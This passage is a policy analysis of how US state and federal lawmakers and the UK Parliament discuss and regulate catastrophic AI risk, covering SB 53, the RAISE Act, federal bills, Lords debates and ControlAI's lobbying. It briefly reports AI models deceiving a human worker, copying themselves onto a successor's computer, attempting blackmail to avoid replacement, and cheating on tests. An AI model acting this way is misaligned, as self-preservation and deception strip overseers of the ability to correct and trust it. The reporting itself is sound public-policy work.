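After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to report on how California should regulate the most advanced models. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version in June.

Between the two, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing, compared two kinds of AI. Software used in decisions such as who gets a job, a home or bail had already caused documented harm, including by giving Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. The risks of the most advanced models were "for the moment, speculative and remote," but the consequences "may be catastrophic or even existential." The committee asked how the legislature should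 weigh the documented harms against the speculative risks.

The committee's staff described laboratory evidence and did not attempt to multiply each harm by its probability. One model had told a human worker that it was visually impaired so that he would solve a test meant to keep out bots, and another had copied itself onto the computer intended for its replacement. The paper noted that experts disagreed considerably about the danger from rogue AI, partly because the evidence was limited, though growing. It also cited the "evidence dilemma" from Bengio's international report.

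According to the committee's summary, the working group's draft sought to make companies produce more evidence. It recommended that companies disclose how they test and secure their models, that outside experts evaluate those models, that companies report dangerous incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. Johnson reports in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* that the final version also called for transparency and whistleblower protections.

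Disclosure is much less burdensome than a moratorium, so it can be worthwhile even if the risk is low, and the information might show whether stricter rules are necessary. But disclosure prevents a disaster only if somebody acts on it. A legislator who believes that extinction is 20% likely within a few years would probably not be satisfied with a law that mainly requires reports.

### SB 53 and "foreseeable and material risk"

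Wiener's second attempt, Senate Bill 53, followed the working group's advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. According to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) adds that the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon.

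The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a July hearing, gives the first figure as 100 people, and a later analysis by the same committee gives it as 50. The lower threshold brought more events within the definition, and smaller disasters are usually more common than large ones.

In SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, "foreseeable" and "material" each require a judgment of likelihood. In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a careful person in the developer's position could have anticipated it, and material if it is important enough to affect a decision. In securities law, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its size. If courts read SB 53 the same way, a 0.1% chance of a pandemic could be material even if a 0.1% chance of a far smaller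 accident was not. But courts may read it differently, and the statute sets no percentage for either word. The word "materially" later in the definition refers to how much the model contributed to the harm.

A company head who has published a p(doom) might find it awkward to argue that a catastrophe was unforeseeable. Amodei, for example, has publicly given a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly." But his figure wouldn't establish that any particular model posed a material risk, because it covers AI from every company and a much broader range of outcomes than the law lists.

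The main duties in California's SB 53 don't depend on how likely a catastrophe is. They apply to any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Such a company must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary for a general audience, notes that the framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. Each company therefore chooses its own thresholds, and two developers could both comply even if one added safeguards at an estimated 1% chance of disaster and the other only at 10%.

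Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, companies must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Legislators might eventually learn more from these summaries than from interviews, because the summaries cover specific systems and come from people who can test them. However, the definition does not require the assessments to be numerical, so comparing two companies could be difficult.

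SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Its July version required a company that released a model despite a catastrophic risk to publish its reasoning.

### New York, Illinois and the sponsors' joint statement

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was at first closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, and prohibited releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53.

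Illinois passed Senate Bill 315 in 2026. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes it as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. The California committee had proposed audits for SB 53 starting in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. An auditor can fairly easily check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but judging whether the company's estimate of catastrophic risk is right would be much harder.

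On September 3, 2026, the sponsors of the three laws proposed a more drastic measure in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They asked AI companies to agree on a common limit, verifiable by outsiders, on the pace of development. They gave no p(doom) and based their case on reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software.

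The statement asks companies to "eliminate the risk" of a catastrophe. Wiener, who signed it, had told Piper two years earlier that his bill was "not about eliminating risk" and that "Life is about risk." Read literally, the new goal sets the acceptable probability at zero, which no company could show it had reached. As a practical test, the sponsors instead want the companies to work together until safety progress has "demonstrably surpassed" the pace at which AI is becoming more capable. Someone would have to decide how to measure both, but that may be easier than estimating the chance of extinction.

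### The federal proposals of 2026

Members of Congress have proposed four measures that would regulate advanced AI directly, but none has become law. Three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The fourth, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban some systems outright.

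| Proposal | What triggers action | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Officials judge a model dangerous | The government could block it, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | A company wants to release an advanced model | It would need approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Officials judge a model dangerous, or a model does unintended harm to a third party | The government could block the model or require slower growth in capabilities; the developer would be liable for the harm |
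| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A system has, or could easily gain, certain capabilities | A ban on development, with up to 20 years in prison for violators |

The three Commerce Department proposals leave officials to decide how much danger is too much when they approve or block a model, because "dangerous" does not specify a probability. Officials could write a numerical limit into later rules or decide case by case. Deciding case by case is more flexible but harder for companies to predict, and a new administration could change the standard without announcing it.

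The Sanders and Casar bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes it as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity." The second test treats the outcome that many people mean by doom as an ability, so a system would meet it even if the chance that it would ever use the ability were one in a million. The first test is loose, since much depends on how many tasks count as a broad range.

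The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Its summary contains no probability or acceptable level of risk. In effect, the sponsors have judged the risk from superintelligence too high at any plausible value. That position is coherent, but bans are among the policies whose merits depend most on p(doom), because they could forgo enormous benefits. A voter who puts the risk at 0.1% might well accept SB 53 and reject the ban.

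### The case for a numerical limit

In other industries, regulators put numbers on catastrophic risk, often outside the statute. For example, an aviation rule requires only that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable," and the figure of one in a billion per flight-hour comes from Federal Aviation Administration guidance on that rule. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying suddenly in an accident, which comes to roughly one in two million a year. The commission does not require each plant to prove that it meets this goal.

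A British safety guideline is a closer comparison to SB 53. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial safety, proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. California's law uses nearly the same number of casualties but does not include a frequency. An extinction risk of 1% a year would be about 50 times the British limit, for an event that would kill 160 million times as many people.

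A probability threshold would remove much of the doubt about what "unreasonable" and "material" mean. It would apply equally to every company, and elected officials could debate it openly instead of leaving each developer to pick its own. Developers would also have to show how they estimated the risk, so outsiders could attack weak assumptions.

The main objection is that nobody can yet tell whether an AI system meets the limit. If an accident has never happened in n years of operation, a common rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that its yearly frequency is below 3/n. Demonstrating a frequency below one in 5,000 this way would take 15,000 accident-free years of operation. Aircraft engineers can instead calculate the frequency from the failure rates of parts, but Jackson and colleagues found no agreed equivalent for AI. A company that had to produce a figure anyway could choose assumptions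 that gave the required answer, and the regulator might then trust the result more than it deserved.

Legislators would also have to decide what the limit covers. If ten developers each stayed just under one in 5,000 a year, and their risks were independent, the total risk would be about one in 500. A limit for each model would allow an even higher total risk, because companies release several models a year.

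A numerical limit is also politically hard to vote for. Suppose Congress accepted a yearly extinction risk of one in 10,000, the original nuclear limit that Russell described to senators. With 340 million Americans, that is an average of 34,000 American deaths a year, close to the number who die on the country's roads. Few members would want to defend that in a campaign, though a law that uses the phrase "unreasonable risk" may permit the same or greater danger.

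Numerical limits look most practical for narrower harms, such as cyberattacks. Investigators can count attacks, and testers can measure how often a model gives a novice working help with one, so a regulator could start by defining an unacceptable rate and revise it as incidents accumulate. No such record exists for extinction, so legislatures have little choice for now but to rely on verbal definitions, capability tests or a ban.

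## Parliaments outside the United States, 2023 to 2026

British parliamentarians have mostly used words and dates to discuss the risk of an AI catastrophe, though a few have quoted the same percentages as American politicians. A House of Lords committee made an early official judgment of how likely such a catastrophe is.

### The Lords committee's report

On September 19, 2023, Baroness Stowell, chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, asked two computer scientists whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, posed a limited risk or an existential one. She didn't ask how likely an existential disaster was, and neither man gave a probability. According to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from language models. Stuart Russell mostly agreed about the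 models of the day but called them "a piece of the puzzle." He said they couldn't yet make and carry out long-term plans, which he thought a machine would need to do to overcome human resistance.

Russell again offered dates, saying that some of his colleagues thought people might have only five years to decide what to do. He was "a little more conservative," but couldn't say with any certainty that it would take more than 20 years. He also described how AI systems that talk to hundreds of millions of people might gradually make China and the West more hostile, until they fought a nuclear war without knowing why. Lord Griffiths said the answer had "frightened the life out of" him. Baroness Harding then brought the discussion back to the next one to three years.

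The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* in February 2024. The committee saw a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" of an existential disaster, but thought it "almost certain" that none would happen within three years and "highly likely" that none would happen within the next decade. The report's summary called wider concerns about existential risk, defined as a global threat to human life, "exaggerated."

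They were more worried about smaller disasters. They judged that a catastrophe causing more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage was not likely within three years, but they couldn't rule it out. The government's chief scientific adviser had told them that there were no agreed warning signs for such an event, and they called this an "intelligence blind spot."

It is hard to tell how the committee arrived at "highly likely." Its discussion of existential risk quotes Russell's remark about 20 years but not his colleagues' figure of five. It also mentions surveys in which people in the industry saw a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. If an existential disaster requires human-level AI, its probability by 2035 can't be higher than 10%. But in Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers, published that January, the combined forecast for machines that outperform humans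 at every task reached 10% in 2027. The committee's phrase is therefore a judgment, like Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%.

Stowell also distrusted the people giving the warnings. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*, she warned against "exaggerated predictions of an AI driven apocalypse, coming from some of the tech firms," which might lead the government to shut out smaller competitors. This is a good reason to be careful with a company head's p(doom), but not to dismiss Russell, who works at a university. A company's warning can also be right even if the company has a commercial motive for giving it.

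### The committee's words as numbers

The committee's chapter on risk doesn't attach numbers to "remote chance," "highly likely" or "almost certain." But British intelligence analysts give all three phrases fixed meanings on a scale called the probability yardstick. The committee may have borrowed the phrases from them. If so, its three statements would translate as follows.

| The committee's judgment | Meaning of the phrase on the yardstick | Implied chance of an existential disaster |
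|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" not to happen within three years | 95 to 100% | 0 to 5% |
| "Highly likely" not to happen within a decade | 80 to 90% | 10 to 20% |
| "Remote chance" of happening, with no date | 0 to 5% | 0 to 5% |

The second row gives the same range as Hinton, 10 to 20%, although the committee thought such fears were exaggerated. It also contradicts the third row, because a disaster can't be more likely to happen within ten years than to happen at all. The members probably didn't mean to give that range. They seem to have wanted a phrase slightly weaker than "almost certain" for the longer period, without working out what it implied about the chance of disaster. An ordinary reader would find "highly likely not" reassuring.

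The National Risk Register, the British government's public list of emergencies that could hit the country, does put numbers on likelihood. For the 2023 edition, officials imagined a reasonable worst case for each risk and put its likelihood in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25%, or above 25%. The likelihoods covered two years for malicious acts and five years for everything else. The committee adopted the register's harm scale but not its likelihood scale. The harm scale is of little use for extinction because its top level starts just above 1,000 deaths. The committee treated existential risk as a separate category.

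The 2023 register's bands are so wide that officials could agree on a rating without agreeing on a figure. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, if spread evenly, comes to at least 5.1% over five years, which would just reach the 5 to 25% band where the register placed a pandemic. The mean estimate in Grace's survey, 14.4% over 100 years, comes to about 0.8% over five years, two bands lower. The register discussed AI as a long-term problem and did not put it in a band.

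The committee recommended that the government publish a separate register of AI risks, preferably aligned with the confidential assessment behind the national risk register. Following this advice closely would have required officials to give each risk a numerical likelihood, which the committee hadn't done for extinction.

The committee's phrases cover periods of three and ten years, while the Hinton quotation in Sanders' bill has no period. Thirteen members agreed on the phrases after taking evidence from 41 witnesses and cited their evidence in footnotes, whereas the bill relies on one man's estimate. But the committee's wording is vaguer than "10 to 20 percent", because readers can take "highly likely" to mean quite different probabilities. A committee could avoid both problems by giving a probability range and a period.

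The three-year period ends in early 2027. No existential disaster has happened so far, but this is weak evidence that the committee was right, since someone who had put the three-year risk at 5% would also have expected none.

### Percentages in the House of Lords

Peers speaking for themselves have quoted figures much as American senators do. On January 8, 2026, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a debate on keeping advanced AI under control. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates, he told the Lords that the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at between 10% and 25%. Amodei's range was for a broader kind of catastrophe, which people might survive, but nobody in the debate corrected Fairfax.

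Three weeks later, on January 29, the Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence, with about four minutes for each speaker (Hansard, 2026). Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, cited a 2022 survey in which, he said, a majority of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that superintelligence would cause an outcome as bad as extinction.

This is close to what Grace's 2022 survey found, but not quite the same. On her broader question about AI's long-run effects, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. When she asked specifically about losing control of AI, the median answer was 10%, so at least half of respondents gave 10% or more. Strasburger may have had this result in mind. Neither question was about superintelligence. He also gave a range of 5 to 20% from "reviews of expert reviews," which he didn't name.

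Strasburger added that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation. He didn't say over what period, but the comparison holds over any relevant period. At the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, a plane would have to fly nonstop for more than 1,100 years to reach a 1% risk.

Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, accepted the figures but opposed a moratorium. He said that serious and knowledgeable people "talk about risks of 10% or so," and thought everyone would agree that this was significant. But he worried more that if only some countries obeyed a moratorium, North Korea or al-Qaeda might build superintelligence first. He preferred to spend almost without limit on monitoring AI systems and developing ways to shut them down. In the break-even calculation, he agreed about p but thought that f, the fraction of the risk a one-sided moratorium would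 remove, was negative.

Other objections were also practical and didn't depend on the size of p(doom). Lord Tarassenko considered a moratorium unenforceable. Baroness Neville-Jones thought one highly desirable but impossible in the short term, since the United States under President Trump would probably obstruct it.

Excluding ministers' replies, peers gave 22 speeches in the two debates, and only three included a probability of catastrophe. Warnings from famous scientists and company heads were more common. Two speakers also quoted Amodei's guess that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work, although there is no obvious way to measure this.

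### Ministers' replies

Neither minister who answered these debates mentioned the percentages. On January 8 Lord Leong told peers that some experts believed AGI could arrive by 2030, and that without a shared scientific understanding the government might underreact to threats or overcorrect against innovation. On January 29 Baroness Lloyd promised "evidence-based foresight" and pointed out that the government's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. She didn't explain how the government would use such tests to judge whether a 10% estimate was reasonable.

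Ministers gave similar answers to direct questions. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, wrote that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence but that the government had to take the possibility seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A government answer in the Lords on January 26, reproduced by Westminster Brief, described continuing debate about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it. On February 3 Baroness Berger asked the government when it expected superintelligence and what the effects might be. Lord Leong again cited experts who thought AI could exceed human abilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026).

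A minister can safely say "some experts believe" because the phrase doesn't commit the government to a position. But members of Parliament then can't tell whether the government thinks 2030 is likely or barely possible.

A shared definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make forecasts about it easier to interpret. The House of Lords Library, the upper house's research service, gave peers a background paper for the January 8 debate. Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, noted that the paper had to define AGI because governments, companies and researchers all use the term differently.

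### ControlAI's briefings

Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, for helping him prepare his speech. ControlAI's staff have privately briefed many British lawmakers, and almost everything known about these briefings comes from the group itself.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI policy adviser García Martínez (2025) describes her meetings with lawmakers between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the lawmakers were members of the House of Commons, a similar share sat in the Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She held eight more meetings with staff only. By the time of her second account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she had doubled her number of meetings. ControlAI later reported briefing more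 than 150 parliamentarians, as well as the prime minister's office.

The group asked lawmakers to sign a statement supporting its campaign. By May 2026, after about 160 meetings, 125 had signed. Of these, 93 sat in the Commons or the Lords, roughly 6% of the members of the two houses. That is an impressive number of signatures for so few meetings, but lawmakers who agree to meet a group that warns about extinction are probably more open to the idea than their colleagues, so the other 94% might be harder to persuade.

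ControlAI attributes its progress to plain speaking rather than to any particular estimate. Andrea Miotti, who runs the group, writes that it informs lawmakers "without mincing words." The group says it aims to create common knowledge, meaning that people know about a problem and know that others know too. Its public list of signatories serves this aim well, because a politician who might feel foolish being the only one to warn about extinction can see that more than a hundred colleagues have already done so. The campaign asks lawmakers to recognize superintelligence as a national security threat, which they could do whether their p(doom) is 1% or 50%.

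Of the four peers who thanked ControlAI or mentioned its briefings in the Lords debates, only Fairfax gave a probability of catastrophe. Strasburger and Markham also quoted percentages but didn't mention the group. So ControlAI probably didn't build its case mainly on p(doom), although a lawmaker could hear a figure in a briefing and leave it out of a speech. Other campaigners help with speeches too. The member who opened a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most advanced AI, according to Westminster Brief.

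Miotti also credits ControlAI's work with prompting two debates in the Lords and a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament, where Malo Bourgon of MIRI was one of the witnesses. The campaign has an obvious interest in claiming that it caused these events. Its influence on legislation is easier to verify. ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the Commons, as reported in Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Sobel introduced it without government backing, and such bills very rarely become law.

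Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 more than 125 lawmakers supported the group's campaign, led by Baroness Berger. In September more than 70 members of the two houses asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's ban. The government replied that the ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

### The Burnham government

On the day in September 2026 that Hubinger published his estimate of more than 10%, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham in the Commons about a different AI issue, a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep people safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

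Darren Jones, a former minister, responded to the warnings from Anthropic researchers with a letter calling for an international treaty. He wrote that the debate ranged from "the end of humanity" to claims of marketing hype, and that governments had to step in "either way." His reasoning is a better argument for a treaty that mainly requires safety testing than for a ban.

On October 1 the AI minister complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and called for a middle ground between that and "boomerism" (PoliticsHome, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026). The government sounded more alarmed by November 30, when Burnham told a Commons committee that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and might soon improve itself without human direction (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). He wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep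 control of it.

That week Narayan, now the AI minister, suggested that he was worried about human extinction (Lynch, 2026, *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*). He may have become more pessimistic since October, but a minister who puts the risk at 2% could consistently worry about extinction and still think colleagues who talk of 20% are doomers.

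## The figures enter bills and floor speeches, 2025 to August 2026

In 2025 more members of Congress, from both parties, began talking openly about losing control of AI, but they usually gave no numbers. Sanders cited Hinton for months without a percentage before putting Hinton's 10 to 20% estimate into a bill in March 2026.

### A hearing about China turns to superintelligence

Sam Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025, before the Commerce Committee chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who favors light regulation. In 2023 Altman had proposed a licensing agency for powerful AI, and Blumenthal had quoted him on extinction. The 2025 discussion was more about how to build AI than how to restrain it. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi complained that Altman now acted as if AI posed no major risks, not even to jobs.

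A House committee that studies competition with China held a hearing on June 25 on why the United States must lead in AI. Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight what he called a "rogue AI army." He said he was working on a bill requiring AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, called the hearing the "most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history."

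Nobody gave a probability of catastrophe at the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's hearing *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), according to the transcript. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, mentioned "10 to 20 percent," but as the share of white-collar jobs that AI might eliminate. In the same five minutes, she called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats and asked whether a loss of control in any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. By then her time had run out, so she requested written answers.

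Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of the witnesses. His colleague Dario Amodei had already put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, but no member asked Clark whether he agreed. Clark gave a date instead of a probability, saying that AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a data center" could be possible by late 2026 or early 2027.

Clark also described an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude sometimes tried to blackmail an executive at a fictional company to avoid being replaced. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried. Clark said he shouldn't be, because American companies look for this behavior and publish what they find, whereas nobody would know if it occurred in Chinese models. Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt "a lot better." His doubt was reasonable, since a company can publish a problem without knowing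 how to fix it.

At this hearing, a legislator dropped the qualifiers from a witness's statement, as often happens when people repeat numerical estimates. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that keeping advanced chips from China was "perhaps one of the most critical" national security issues of the time. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, later credited Beall with calling "this" the most important national security challenge of our time, apparently meaning the AI race as a whole. Beall didn't correct him.

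Johnson said that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, but then asked whether too much attention to safety would slow the United States down. Clark said he saw no tradeoff so far and compared AI safety to airbags, which had helped sell cars. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defense think tank, answered the same question "Absolutely." The members were weighing the danger of losing control of AI against the danger of losing to China, without an estimate of either. A member who feared both could easily conclude that the country should go faster.

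Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked for a "red line" that the United States couldn't let China cross. Beall said the danger would start when an AGI-level system could build its own successors, and Moran agreed. A legislator can watch for that ability without an estimate of p(doom), but choosing it as the red line still depends on a judgment of probability. Someone who thought self-improving AI had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster would see no reason to draw the line there. Beall also urged Congress to set up a classified program to test models for loss of control, so that members would have data.

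### From "a real chance" to a percentage

In a July 2025 interview, Sanders said that very knowledgeable people feared humans wouldn't be able to control AI, which he called "kind of the doomsday scenario." In November he appeared with Hinton at Georgetown University. The student newspaper, The Hoya, reported that Hinton said AI agents would develop their own goals, such as staying in existence.

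Soon afterward Sanders wrote a Guardian article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, that gave many percentages for jobs. For example, a report he had released said that AI and robotics could replace 40% of registered nurses and 65% of teaching assistants within a decade. On the loss of human control, he gave no number and cited only Hinton's opinion that AI would eventually become smarter than people. He made a similar point on CNN in December, also without a number, according to Fox News' *Sanders rails against AI*.

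In a Senate floor speech on February 25, 2026, Sanders warned that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs over ten years, including those of 47% of truck drivers and 89% of fast-food workers, according to the Congressional Record. On what he called the existential threat, he said that many experts, including Hinton, had told him there was "a real chance" of humans losing control to AI.

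The job figures give the share of jobs that AI could replace in a stated period. They look more exact than "a real chance," but they aren't probabilities, because "could" doesn't specify how likely the replacement is. "A real chance" does describe a likelihood, though very vaguely. Its closest match on the British intelligence scale is probably "realistic possibility," which means 40 to 50%, while "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20%. A senator could therefore give listeners opposite impressions of Hinton's estimate by calling it "a real chance" or "highly unlikely," without changing the number.

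Sanders told the Senate that he would soon introduce legislation to ban new AI data centers, and he did so four weeks later. The bill seems to be where he first used Hinton's percentage publicly. In his speech, Sanders recounted what Hinton had told him. The bill's findings, however, consist mostly of quotations, so he may have included "10 to 20 percent" because it is short and easy to quote.

### The company Hinton keeps in the bill

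The U.S. Senate bill's first finding is that experts and industry leaders have warned of "catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI. The bill then lists ten people, with Hinton ninth. He is the only one who is neither a company head nor a billionaire, and the bill gives the net worth of five of the others. His is also the only entry about extinction, though Elon Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" could be read as another. Most of the rest concern jobs. One entry only describes the size and electricity use of a data center that Mark Zuckerberg is building in Louisiana, and contains no warning.

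| Person | Prediction in the bill | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | AI will fully automate most white-collar work | 12 to 18 months |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs | 1 to 5 years |
| Jim Farley, Ford | AI will eliminate half of U.S. white-collar jobs | 10 years |
| Bill Gates | AI will make humans unnecessary for "most things" | 10 years |
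| Elon Musk | AI and robots will replace all jobs | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity | None |

Hinton's prediction is the only one with a probability, but it has no deadline, so no number of safe years could show that it was wrong. Sanders had quoted Suleyman's forecast in February, so anyone can check by August 2027 whether it came true. The bill also leaves out that Hinton called his estimate a "wild guess," as Fortune reported.

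Sanders mostly distrusts the people he quotes. He told the Senate that billionaires were investing in AI to increase their wealth and power. He granted that AI's leaders might be wrong about details, but thought Congress should take their predictions seriously. A company head who says his product will replace most workers may be warning of a danger or promoting the product to employers. This is less of a concern with Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely.

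Sanders had other estimates to choose from. Amodei and Musk, who appear in the same list, have both given percentages for an AI catastrophe, but the bill quotes them on other subjects. It mentions no surveys and no skeptics, such as Yann LeCun. The bill could have stated that about half of AI researchers surveyed in 2023 saw at least a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years. That would have been less memorable, but members would have learned who was asked, about what outcome and over what period.

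A second list in the findings shows support for regulation and pauses, but two of the people cited gave conditional support that does not extend to this bill. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused, and Amodei said he would favor trying to slow down if other countries did. The bill's moratorium would start in the United States whether or not other countries joined. The bill would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, which might encourage some of them to join, but China could continue with chips it already had or made itself.

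### What the moratorium would do about extinction

The moratorium would end only after Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions. One condition is federal approval of AI products, partly to ensure that they don't threaten the future of humanity. Others are that companies share their wealth with the public, and that new data centers create union jobs, receive no subsidies and don't raise anyone's electricity bill. The reasons for most of these conditions don't depend on Hinton's estimate of the risk.

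The bill would also require the energy secretary to report on data centers every three months, covering at least eleven subjects. These include noise, wages and cooling chemicals, but none concerns what the AI models can do or whether they are safe. Companies could keep running existing data centers and could still train a more dangerous model there. Freezing construction would probably slow the growth of AI, but it is hard to estimate how far it would lower the risk of extinction, especially if development moved abroad.

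A member who thinks extinction is impossible could still vote for the bill because of its effects on jobs and electricity. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat and Sanders' partner on the bill, made roughly that case in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. She cited government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and rising electric bills. She also spoke of "existential harm" to "our society," which a society can suffer without anyone dying. The announcement doesn't include Hinton's percentage.

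Sanders didn't use the number consistently after that either. In his Wall Street Journal article *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, published after the bill's introduction, he went back to "a real chance," but now of the end of humanity and not just a loss of control. He used the percentage again in late April in a statement on X, which Kashmir Reader reprinted in *Bernie Sanders quotes world's biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026). He evidently treated the phrase and the number as interchangeable.

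### A research bill with no percentage

Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, made a much smaller proposal on the same subject. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from his office, describes a bill to fund research on detecting and preventing self-awareness, ambition and self-preservation in AI systems. Sherman consulted Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, while developing the bill, and says the book's title summarizes the risk.

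The title puts the probability of doom close to 100% if somebody builds superintelligence, but leaves open how likely anyone is to build it. Sherman also argues by analogy with the Neanderthals, who fared badly when a more intelligent species arrived, but he gives no percentage of his own.

He hardly needs one, because he asks for only "a few million" dollars. Suppose the research cost $10 million and removed just one millionth of the risk. For a disaster that killed everyone in the United States, with each life valued at $13 million as before, the break-even probability would be

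$10 million / (0.000001 × $4.42 quadrillion) ≈ 0.23%.

This is the same threshold as for a $100 billion policy that removes 1% of the risk. Most p(doom) estimates in the surveys and tournaments are above it. But anyone who took the book's title literally would probably want to stop superintelligence, not just study it, and the bill does not ban it. Sherman also overstates his case when he writes that "virtually no research" is under way on the problem. The blackmail experiment Clark described to the House was research on it.

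### The Capitol event of April 2026

By the spring of 2026, worry about AI had spread well beyond Sanders and his allies. The Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House subcommittee roundtable on April 16 at which members of both parties raised concerns. A Democrat worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might refuse, on moral grounds, to let American forces kill, which would also be a loss of control but a very different danger from human extinction.

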